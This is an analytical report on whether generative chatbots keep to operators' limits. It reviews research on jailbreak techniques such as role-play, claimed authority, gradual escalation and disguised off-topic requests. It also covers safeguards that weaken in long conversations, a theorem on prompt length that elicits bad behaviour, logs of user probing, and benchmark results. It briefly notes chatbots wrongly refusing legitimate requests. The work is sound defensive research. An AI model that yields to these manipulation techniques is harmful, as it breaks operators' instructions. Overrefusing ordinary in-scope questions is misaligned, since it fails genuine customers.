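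Wallace and colleagues' 2024 complaint that models did not rank instructions is thus out of date for some models but still accurate for others. Among the Gemma 4 models, using the system prompt helped more as model size increased. All eight models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the 41 conflicts concerned format and style, so the results may not carry over to dangerous requests.

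### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so the admission is good evidence that the problem existed. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often safeguards failed or after how many messages.

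OpenAI has worked on the problem since. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes for cases in which risk emerges over time. Both concern people in distress, and they don't show whether a parcel company's chatbot will still withhold refunds after fifty messages.

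In one test, Guo and colleagues used conversations of several turns in which people had tried to get earlier OpenAI models to break their instructions. GPT-5-Mini followed the operator's instructions over the user's in 83% of these conversations before the new training and 95% afterwards. This shows that training helps in extended conversations, but it does not show how compliance changes from the fifth turn to the fiftieth.

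That change is difficult to measure in isolation. McCauley and colleagues note that a longer test also changes the difficulty of the task, the amount of text and what has happened earlier in the conversation, so any of these could cause a drop in compliance.

### Trying again

Even a chatbot that nearly always keeps to its rules is exposed to users who keep trying. Suppose each attempt to obtain a £500 promise succeeds with probability p, regardless of the other attempts. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

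1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts. For a script that contains no such promise and copies no text from the customer, p is zero, and the probability of success stays zero for any number of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. At a temperature near zero, a customer who sends the same words in 100 new conversations gets practically the same reply each time, so the 100 attempts amount to one. Limits also differ in strength. If half of a chatbot's limits give way 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 1%, but 100 independent attempts on a randomly chosen limit have only about a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with about 63% if every limit gave way 1% of the time.

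Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the user. Someone who learns from each refusal can improve the next attempt and reuse any wording that works.

Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and offered a bounty, usually $510, shared among those who broke the same target. Participants could revise their messages as often as they liked. The table compares their success with what the formula predicts from the average number of attempts and the success rate per attempt.

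| Version of GPT-5-Mini | Attempts per task | Success per attempt | Predicted success per task | Actual success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.84 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| After ranking training | 52.39 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second model checking replies | 43.08 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

The actual rates are all lower than predicted, which is expected if some tasks were much harder than others. The comparison is rough because the rates per attempt are rounded and some participants tried more often than others. Still, participants broke more than one in nine tasks on the trained model, even though only about one in 250 attempts succeeded.

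### A theorem about long enough prompts

The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* includes a formula for a prompt length that is enough to bring out a behaviour that training has made rare. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and describe the model's output P as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

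P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The theorem assumes that:

- α, the weight of the bad component before any prompt, is above zero, however small.
- The bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on average when measured in natural logarithms, however long the text already is.

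Then for any ε above zero, there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε.

In the proof, each sentence typical of the bad component, P₋, multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that β lies between 5 and 20 and log(1/α) between 18 and 30. With β = 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. If the odds start at one to a billion, they reach about one to two after four sentences and about 72 to one after five.

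With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.9 sentences for this case. If training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the number would still be only 6.3.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to a model with a system prompt, under some further assumptions. The length of user text guaranteed to work grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt, so the operator's instructions delay the user but do not stop him. In a conversation, the user needs additional text to overcome the model's own well-behaved replies.

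The assumptions are strong. A language model gives every token some probability, but this does not prove that it contains a distinct component that stays badly behaved after any prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a component from a real model. Instead, they fed Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model, sentences from a copy trained to behave badly. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, or about four with a system prompt. A customer has no such copy, but the formula gives only an upper limit on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may also work.

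The theorem also covers only what the model generates. Its nearest equivalent to an outside check is a version in which software generates n replies and sends the one with the best score. With β = 5 and 100 replies, a user needs a prompt only about one sentence longer to break the rule, because the software has to send one of the replies even if all of them are bad. The theorem does not apply to a separate check that can reject every reply and send the fallback. If the company's payment code refuses any refund above £20, no prompt can change that, although the model may still promise a larger one. A trained classifier used as the check can also make mistakes, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often one message would get past both the model and the classifier.

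## Who probes chatbots, how, and how often?

How much these weaknesses matter to the parcel company depends on how many customers look for them, and why. Nobody has measured this for chatbots in general. Researchers have logs from a few public chatbots, screenshots that users chose to post, interviews with enthusiasts and a survey of British adults. The oldest evidence is about abuse, which is not quite the same as probing, since a customer who calls the parcel chatbot an idiot may not be trying to find out anything. He is still using it in a way its designers did not intend, as people did with chatbots long before language models.

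### Abuse of early chatbots

Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky, a chatbot for entertainment, went online in 1997. It added what its users typed to a database and chose its replies by comparing the current conversation with earlier ones, so it was not purely scripted. It often claimed to be human because most of its users had claimed the same. Filters kept most obscenities out of its replies.

In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, De Angeli and Carpenter studied a chatbot's log for one day, 22 November 2004. They selected all 103 conversations in which the user had typed more than 20 messages, along with 43 shorter ones chosen at random, then dropped ten that were mostly in languages other than English. They listed the 147 most common stems (words without their endings) of the nouns, verbs and adjectives that users typed, and about 10% were insulting or offensive. Fourteen conversations,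 or about 11% of the English ones by their count, were mainly about hard-core sex.

Neither figure is a rate of abuse per message. The first is a share of a list of word stems, each counted once however often people typed it, although Times Higher Education reported it as 10% of the words used. The most common swearword occurred 70 times, compared with 1,751 times for "you". The sample also over-represents persistent visitors because it includes every long conversation but only some of the short ones.

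Some of these users were also probing. They typed nonsense words, possibly to test the program, and called it a liar when it contradicted something it had told them earlier. De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that users were abusive because they saw themselves as masters and the chatbot as a slave. Privacy probably contributed too, since the abuse was milder and less frequent in an earlier study in which De Angeli asked people to talk to a chatbot for a week and hand in their logs. She also told Times Higher Education that some of Jabberwacky's visitors treated it with respect, like a new friend.

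De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, reviewed several early systems and concluded that verbal abuse was common whatever the chatbot was for and wherever people used it, so it was not limited to chatbots that, like Jabberwacky, invited aimless talk. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, measured abuse directed at three systems. At least three annotators, drawn from eight gender studies students, rated each message from +1 (friendly) to −3 (strongly abusive), and any negative rating counted as abuse.

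| System | How it worked | Which messages the researchers used | Ratings that marked abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 2002–2007 | Rules that turned the user's words into open questions | A sample chosen with the help of keywords | 21.2% |
| Alana v2, 2017–2018 | Voice chatbot on Amazon's Alexa that mixed small talk with facts about things the user mentioned | A sample chosen in the same way | 27.2% |
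| CarbonBot, 2019–2020 | Task-based text assistant that tried to sell carbon offsets for flights | All of them | 6.7% |

ELIZA's abuse figure is three times CarbonBot's, but the two aren't comparable because the messages were sampled differently. For ELIZA and Alana, Cercas Curry and colleagues grouped conversations by the share of sentences containing a term from two long lists of profanities and hate speech, then drew messages at random from six groups, in which that share ranged from zero to 25%. This gave them plenty of abuse to study, but it made conversations containing such terms much more common in the sample than in the logs. Only the CarbonBot figure is close to a real rate, and some users may have held back because CarbonBot told them it was recording them for research.

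The comparison does show that people insult rule-based chatbots too. Across the three systems, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the chatbot itself.

### What Tay's users could change

With most chatbots, a user's behaviour affects only their own conversation, but Microsoft's Tay was an exception because it was meant to learn from the people it talked to. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages. The company suspended it after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a vulnerability.

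Learning was only part of the problem with Tay. Users dictated many of its worst tweets by asking it to "repeat after me", and any template that copies the user's words has the same weakness. Microsoft never disclosed whether it had built this feature or Tay had learned it. Other offensive tweets were Tay's own replies, such as a denial of the Holocaust when asked about it. Tay also had safe, scripted answers on certain sensitive subjects, but such a script covers only the subjects its writers thought of.

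When a chatbot reuses what users tell it, the set of replies it can give may grow after launch beyond what a pre-launch review covered. A few dozen users working together can also get replies that none of them could have got alone. The person who receives an offensive reply may never have probed the chatbot. If the parcel chatbot stored customers' phrases and reused them, for example, one customer's insult could reach the next.

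Jabberwacky had the same design, but its filters and the privacy of each visitor's conversation limited the damage. Developers of today's generative chatbots may also train on users' conversations, but only when preparing a later version, which gives them time to remove the worst material. The model's parameters do not change during a conversation.

### Screenshots of Luda

Luda was a Korean chatbot with the persona of a female student in her twenties. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its replies as generated, in the style of a messaging app. Fans set up an online community to share their conversations, and Cho and colleagues collected the screenshots posted there from 1 to 8 January 2021, before many trolls arrived. Filtering left 639 dialogues. Three researchers judged each dialogue's topic from the screenshot,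 then its purpose from the screenshot and the post's title.

| Apparent purpose | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 314 | 49.1% |
| Technical test, such as typing errors on purpose or checking its memory | 114 | 17.8% |
| Finding out its views on social issues | 72 | 11.3% |
| Dating game, or making it submissive | 64 | 10.0% |
| Seeing how it reacts to hate speech or sexual harassment | 54 | 8.5% |
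| Extracting private information | 21 | 3.3% |

About half of the users were testing something, and the largest group simply wanted to know how good the software was.

A conversation's topic often indicated the user's purpose, but not reliably. Romantic conversations were not always dating games. In some dialogues about hateful or controversial subjects, Luda had raised the subject, and the user, who was not testing anything, posted the result in astonishment. Other users mentioned something ordinary, such as the address for a chicken delivery, and got back what looked like a stranger's private details. Only some of these users had hoped for this. Others got sexual replies while carefully avoiding any word that a filter might catch.

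An operator who flags conversations by subject will therefore accuse some innocent users and miss some who are probing. The three researchers agreed only moderately about purpose even with the title to help them, and the operator of a customer-service chatbot has no title to read. The researchers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.604, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The percentages describe conversations that people chose to post in one forum. People were less likely to post a dull conversation than a shocking one, so tests may well have made up a smaller share of all conversations with Luda.

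### People who do it on purpose

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, asked 28 people why they deliberately got language models to misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with those most active in online discussions and asked each for further names. The group included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed the inventory of a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve women and other non-male practitioners, but only four agreed to take part.

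Most of the interviewees probed chatbots in their own time, mainly out of curiosity and for fun. One said he got trapped for an hour or two in something he had not meant to try. Many were also worried about harm and wanted the public, or the companies, to see how easily the safeguards failed before anyone built something important on the chatbots. A few did it as their job or hoped to get such a job, and some enjoyed the attention. One interviewee's tweet of a rap song rewritten in the style of Chaucer reached about 100,000 people.

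The interviewees said that they did not want to harm anyone or break the law. Inie and colleagues concede that people would be unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also studied attacks that people share openly, and they define the activity, which they call red teaming (a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses), as non-malicious. The sample was therefore unlikely to include people who attack chatbots for gain and keep quiet about it. The interviews are good evidence that harmless motives exist and are strong enough to occupy people for an afternoon, but not of what proportion of all attackers have them.

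Two distinctions from the interviews are useful to an operator: whether the user wanted the harmful output, and who is exposed to it. Somebody who spends twenty turns goading a chatbot into rudeness will not be very shocked by it. If the parcel chatbot insults the customer who provoked it in a private chat, the damage is mostly to the company's reputation. But if the chatbot can post in public or message other people, the customer can use it to insult others.

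Conversation length matters less for some limits than for others. As Inie and colleagues point out, a model that reveals sensitive information after twenty turns is still a serious risk, because nobody can predict when it will do so again.

Inie and colleagues cite an experiment in which 92 people of varied backgrounds tried to jailbreak models. Participants without technical training also succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better.

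### Types of probing

Researchers have drawn up many lists of what these people try, and Inie and colleagues alone distinguish 35 techniques. Five broad types are enough to compare the two kinds of chatbot. In each example below, the customer wants the scripted parcel chatbot to promise them £500.

| Type | What the customer does | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for the promise outright | Sends the fallback, or the approved reply about refunds |
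| Role-play or fiction | Puts the promise into a game or story | Sends the fallback, because it has no state for games or stories |
| Claimed authority | Says that he is a manager, or exempt from the rules | Takes no account of the claim, unless a form asks for it |
| Gradual approach | Starts with something small and keeps asking for a little more | Moves only between the states its designers wrote |
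| Disguise as an in-scope task | Presents the request as part of a delivery query | Handles whatever delivery query it recognises |

A generative chatbot can respond to all five types. A scripted chatbot usually meets the first four with the same fallback message, whether the user pleads, invents a story or claims to be the chief executive, so he can't tell from the reply which approach came closest to working.

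Users can deceive a scripted chatbot by giving it false information. A customer who reports an intact parcel as damaged goes through the full damage procedure and gets the money if it ends in an automatic refund. Similarly, if a form asks "Are you the account holder?" and accepts "yes" as proof, anyone can claim that authority by typing "yes". A customer could tell the same lies on a paper form. The company can defend itself by checking the claims, for example with a photograph or a login, and it needs those checks just as much if it replaces the script with a language model.

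Indirect attacks on generative chatbots are at least as popular as direct ones. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) summarises earlier research that found 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Members repeatedly used unrestricted personas, storytelling, invented settings and claims to be exempt from the usual safety rules. The paper also cites work in which appeals to emotion, authority and logic made jailbreaks considerably more successful.

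*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gives counts from a challenge in which participants attacked models on nine tasks. Most conversations combined several techniques. Among those that relied on one, the most common technique was giving the request a harmless-seeming context (51 cases from 36 people), followed by manipulating the wording (41 cases) and working towards the goal step by step (36 cases). Only the harmless-seeming context succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. These numbers depend on the tasks the organisers set. One task, breaking an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%, so high that the researchers left it out of one comparison.

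### Counting attempts in conversation logs

The largest collections of real conversations come from services that researchers opened to the public. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers collect and publish what they wrote. The collection has about 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

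Zhao and colleagues first looked for attempts by running two toxicity classifiers, which score text for things like insults, threats and sexual content. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. One classifier labelled 88.5% of the toxic messages as sexual. Much of what it flagged may therefore have been erotic fiction, which users of other chatbots write without meeting any limit.

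The second method was to search for jailbreak prompts copied from the internet, which many users had pasted in word for word. The seven most common appeared 9,845 times. Their user counts add up to 1,297, which is at most about 0.6% of the addresses, since some people may have used more than one prompt. Some users were very persistent. One prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each.

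A copied jailbreak prompt is much better evidence of intent than a toxic message, since nobody pastes one in by accident. But this count misses everyone who used a different prompt or wrote their own, so 0.6% underestimates the share of WildChat users who tried to get past a limit. The 10.46% figure for toxic messages doesn't measure that share.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six collections into a set of 2,224,629 conversations. WildChat supplies 990,372 of them, so the set is not independent of WildChat. Others come from a website where people shared their most remarkable ChatGPT conversations, and from two events at the DEF CON hacker conference where the organisers invited people to attack models.

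Creo and colleagues sorted the conversations by toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.5:

- If the user's side was toxic and the chatbot's was not, they counted an unsuccessful jailbreak. There were 73,941 of these.
- If both sides were toxic, they counted a successful one. There were 36,288.
- They classed everything else, about 95% of the total, as normal.

Intent is hard to measure on this scale, but the measure used instead gives odd results. A user who swears at the chatbot over a cooking recipe counts as attempting a jailbreak, and the attempt may count as successful if the chatbot repeats the swearword. The measure can also classify a user as normal when he politely asks for help with a crime and gets it.

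The effect on any estimate can be large. Suppose a classifier flags a share s of the real attempts and a share f of all other conversations. If the real attempts make up a share r of the total, the share it flags is

q = s·r + f·(1 − r), so that r = (q − f) / (s − f).

The classifier flags about 5% of the conversations in this collection. Nobody has measured its error rates on them, so the true share containing real attempts is uncertain. If the classifier catches half of the real attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, the true share is about 8%. If it catches half but wrongly flags 4% of the others, the true share is about 2%.

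### Are attempts more complicated than ordinary talk?

Creo and colleagues mainly aimed to compare the language of attempts with that of ordinary conversation. For a sample of about 104,000 conversations, they calculated twelve measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how easily a language model could predict the text. They compared successful attempts, unsuccessful attempts and normal conversations in pairs on each measure, for a total of 36 comparisons.

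With so much data, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so they measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. Zero means complete overlap. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the value was below 0.15 in absolute value, which they treat as negligible. The largest was 0.20, for length in successful versus normal conversations. Leaving ties aside, this means one group's messages were longer in about 60% of random pairs, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

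Creo and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become, so the idea of an endless arms race is mistaken. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. If many of the "attempts" are only rude or sexual conversation, they will resemble other conversation. The measures also capture the surface of a text rather than the idea behind it, so they could miss a very clever trick in a short, plain sentence. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might develop more sophisticated attacks, which ordinary users could then copy.

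An operator who filters out long or strangely written messages would miss most of what this collection counts as attempts and would block many ordinary customers.

In the WildChat conversations, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month, while that of the chatbot's replies dropped in June 2023. Both Creo and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to updates by OpenAI. Users seem to have kept trying even though they succeeded less often.

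### How reliable are the success rates?

For the seven copied prompts, Zhao and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if either classifier flagged the reply. Success rates ranged from 15.8%, for the prompt with the most users, to 71.2%. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so these rates don't describe current models, and even for the older models they depend on how success was judged.

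The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models, with the replies judged in three ways. For attacks that used languages with little training text, the average success rate was 96.0% when a program searched the replies for keywords, but 2.7% when another language model graded them using scoring instructions. Keyword methods usually look for stock refusal phrases, so they can count gibberish or a differently worded refusal as a success.

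They also sent each request 100 times without changing it. By keyword, every request eventually succeeded. By the stricter method, half did.

### Why logs give no rate for all users

Even a perfect classifier could not produce a rate for chatbot users in general from these logs, because the rate depends on whose conversations are included. When Zhao and colleagues applied one of their classifiers to several collections, the share of user messages it flagged varied almost fortyfold: 6.05% in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another free public service, and 0.16% in conversations that people had chosen to share on ShareGPT.

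A free service without accounts probably attracts people who would rather not try something under their own name. The warning about publication probably keeps others away, including people who have a confidential question or are planning a serious crime. A family may share one internet address and a single user may have several, so the number of addresses can differ from the number of users. None of these collections comes from a company's customer service, where people mostly arrive with a problem to solve and are often logged in.

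Companies that do have such data publish little of it. In 2023, six weeks after launching its chatbot My AI, Snap said that only 0.01% of the bot's replies were undesirable, according to Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge*. The figure covers bad replies, not attempts to elicit them, and the article does not explain how Snap calculated it.

### A survey of ordinary users

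A survey doesn't depend on which users appear in chat logs. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 adults in June and July 2024. The sample was chosen to represent the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and 906 of these weekly users completed the main survey properly.

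Of the weekly users Grosse and Ebert surveyed, 351 remembered a chatbot refusing a request. About two-thirds of them (231) said they had tried to get the refused output anyway, 114 once and 117 several times. Those 231 were about 28% of everyone who answered the questions on refusals.

The 28% is a share of people, not conversations, so it doesn't contradict the much lower figures from the logs. Someone who tried to get round a refusal in two of a thousand conversations is among the 28%. The question also covered any attempt, successful or not, and asking again more politely would qualify. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this, and suggest that people were exploring a new technology.

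The survey also has weaknesses. People may forget a refusal or, even in an anonymous survey, prefer not to mention what they asked for. In early trials, volunteers found the questions on jailbreaking unclear, and the researchers had to rewrite them. Nearly everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, so the results concern general assistants more than company chatbots. The data is also two years old. Models now refuse different things, and weekly users in 2024 were probably keener on the technology than weekly users today.

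### Malice, play and mistaken refusals

Grosse and Ebert also asked about motives. Entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and getting a specific piece of information were about equally common, and some people gave more than one. Malice was not an option, so the survey can't separate a burglar who wanted specific information from a crime novelist who wanted the same.

None of the studies described here measures how much probing is malicious. The logs do not record intent, and the interviews exclude malicious attackers by design. However, Cho and colleagues report that some of Luda's users set out to extract private details and then posted them maliciously, and Axios mentions people who hoped to make money or spread misinformation. The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of criminals, since a bored teenager can make far more attempts than a careful fraudster.

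Other users cross a limit without meaning to. Snap reported that My AI's most common type of bad reply was repeating inappropriate words from the user's question. A parcel customer who quotes an abusive driver in his complaint could get such a reply, and the log would then contain toxic language from both sides. Under the definition Creo and colleagues use, this exchange would count as a successful jailbreak.

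Other users have a reasonable request that the chatbot wrongly refuses. One respondent to Grosse and Ebert's survey said that the chatbot had misinterpreted his message and that he had been doing nothing wrong. Another had run into trouble with a gory scene while writing a book. If the parcel chatbot refuses to discuss a delivery of kitchen knives because it misclassifies the question as one about weapons, the customer will rephrase it (an indirect request), explain himself (a harmless context) and perhaps mention that he is a chef (a claim of authority), all truthfully.

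A scripted chatbot would treat this customer no better. Explanations have no effect on it, so he would have to find a wording that matches the right intent or reach a human. A generative chatbot can at least change its reply when he explains, but someone else can use the same flexibility by lying, possibly in exactly the same words.

This makes it risky to punish users for trying again. Snap was considering restricting some accounts' access to My AI. If the parcel company restricted every customer who persisted after a refusal, it would lock out the chef as well as the fraudster.

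## How well do generative chatbots keep to the job an operator gives them?

The parcel company wants its chatbot to answer the chef who asks about a delivery of kitchen knives, and to decline to do a child's history homework. Researchers have to measure both abilities in the same model, because a chatbot that refused everything would avoid the homework but be useless. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested both in 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six commercial ones. The paper uses the term "operational safety" for the ability to accept questions that belong to a chatbot's job and refuse the rest.

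### Twenty-one assistants

Lei and colleagues wrote 21 system prompts, each for an assistant with a single purpose, such as booking accommodation or helping patients prepare for medical visits. The bank assistant's prompt limits it to balance enquiries, card activation and general banking questions. The prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, warns it about users who try to change its rules, and includes a fallback sentence for all other requests and examples of good replies. These instructions are probably more careful than those many operators write, so vague wording does not explain the poor results.

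Each assistant received three kinds of question:

- **In scope:** 50 questions about the assistant's own job. GPT-5 wrote them, and three people had to agree that each one belonged there.
- **Plainly off topic:** 3,351 short items from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to accounting. Every assistant got the same items.
- **Disguised:** the same exam items after another language model had rewritten them as long role-plays that resemble a task from the assistant's field. The rewritten versions also pressed the assistant not to refuse. An automatic check found the original question intact in about 99% of them.

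Lei and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi, but the figures below are for English unless otherwise stated.

Three large models, Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters), Qwen-3 (235 billion) and Gemma-3 (27 billion), refused an average of 87.76% of plain off-topic questions and 17.04% of disguised ones, so they failed on 12.24% and 82.96%. The paper's introduction gives these failure rates as 12.24% and 70.72%, but the second figure is a mistake. It is the difference in percentage points between the two refusal rates. Across all twelve models in the main comparison, the average failure rates are 30.3% on plain questions and 74.2% on disguised ones.

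### One score for two kinds of mistake

To rank the models, Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score. If A is the percentage of in-scope questions the model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions, then

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A chatbot that refused everything would score 0, where an ordinary average would give it 50. Qwen-3 (235B) accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of disguised ones. Its R is therefore (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, and its score is

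2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

| Model | In-scope accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
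| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

The score gives disguised questions as much weight as plain ones, although few customers are likely to send disguised ones. A worse chatbot can therefore score higher, as Mistral (24B) does against Qwen-3 (235B) by a small margin. Suppose the parcel company receives 10,000 messages, of which 9,500 are about parcels and 500 are disguised off-topic questions. At the rates in the table, Mistral would answer about 118 of the disguised questions and Qwen-3 about 357. But Mistral would also refuse about 2,550 of the parcel messages, compared with about 90 for Qwen-3, so nearly any operator would choose Qwen-3.

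A scripted chatbot would do well on this test because it has no prewritten answer to an astronomy question, however the user presents it. If its classifier recognised 80% of in-scope questions, and its fallbacks and irrelevant approved replies all counted as refusals, it would score 88.9, almost the same as GPT-5. But it would fail one in five customers who asked in-scope questions, while GPT-5 would fail about one in a hundred.

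### Which models did well

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both plain and disguised off-topic questions and rarely refused anything in scope. The cheaper models from the same companies did much worse. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain exam questions but refused most of the disguised ones. Perhaps it treated the plain questions as harmless but treated the pressure not to refuse in the disguised ones as an attack.

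All of these models have successors. In McCauley and colleagues' 2026 tests, newer models mostly kept to topic limits, but the tests did not use this kind of disguise. Even a model that scores highly can still break its limits. Lei and colleagues show both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model answering a forbidden coding question after further rewriting, though they withhold the method.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply. How a developer trains them may affect whether they stay on topic more than the reasoning itself does. Lei and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes chatbots easier to lead off topic, but their results for the Qwen-3 family are mixed. They tested seven sizes with and without reasoning. For five of these, they used the same model with reasoning on or off, and all five scored lower with it on. For the other two, the developer had released a separate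 reasoning version, and both of these scored much higher than their counterparts. The 30B reasoning version scored 88.64, the highest of any open-weight model in the study.

Most models refused disguised questions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 (235B), for example, refused 28.70% in English, 39.62% in Chinese and 61.57% in Hindi. Lei and colleagues translated the disguises from English, which may have made some of them less convincing.

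### After the first off-topic answer

Lei and colleagues used a human-resources assistant to test whether one concession makes the next more likely, which Ashley Beauchamp's conversation with DPD's chatbot could not show. They began each conversation with a disguised question that the model was known to answer, and then asked another off-topic question.

Without the earlier exchange, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 99.60% of plain off-topic questions and 68.92% of disguised ones. After it, those rates fell to 52.99% and 2.79%. Mistral (24B) still refused nearly every plain question, but its refusals of disguised questions fell from 92.92% to 29.17%. Qwen-3 (30B) had the smallest drop on disguised questions, from 94.89% to 69.54%. An operator could remove this effect by starting a fresh conversation after an off-topic reply, but genuine customers would then have to repeat themselves.

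### Longer instructions and reminders

Lei and colleagues also divided their system prompts into eight parts and tested the models as they added one part at a time. Mistral (24B) refused 6.76% of disguised questions with only the opening part and 76.60% with all eight. But the longer prompt also reduced its acceptance of in-scope questions from 90.57% to 71.73%. Llama-3.3 (70B) barely improved, with its refusal rate for disguised questions rising from 0.17% to 4.00%. Its refusals of plain off-topic questions peaked at six parts and then declined, so adding instructions does not always help.

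Another approach is to have the software add a reminder after each user message, so that it is the last thing the model reads before replying. Lei and colleagues tried two:

- **Return to the instructions:** the model has to disregard the text above, concentrate on the system prompt and decide whether to answer.
- **Shorten the question:** the model has to reduce the user's message to the simplest equivalent question, then decide whether to answer. This should strip away a disguise.

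The table shows how the overall score changed.

| Model | No reminder | Return to the instructions | Shorten the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 53.9 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 65.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 70.3 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Mistral (24B) | 80.0 | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 63.8 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 71.4 | 83.6 |

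For Llama-3.3 (70B), one added instruction raised refusals of disguised questions from 4.21% to 85.43%, with almost no drop in acceptance of in-scope questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same instruction cut acceptance of in-scope questions from 96.67% to 56.57%. Reminding Mistral (24B) of its instructions helped in English, but in Hindi it left the model accepting only 18.57% of in-scope questions. An operator should therefore test a reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use, and with plenty of ordinary questions.

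The reminders also had an easy opponent, because nobody had changed the disguises to counter them.

Extra training was less successful. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 examples of in-scope and off-topic questions, and the score of Qwen-3 (4B) fell from 50.92 to 8.89. This is evidence against training on so few examples, not against training in general.

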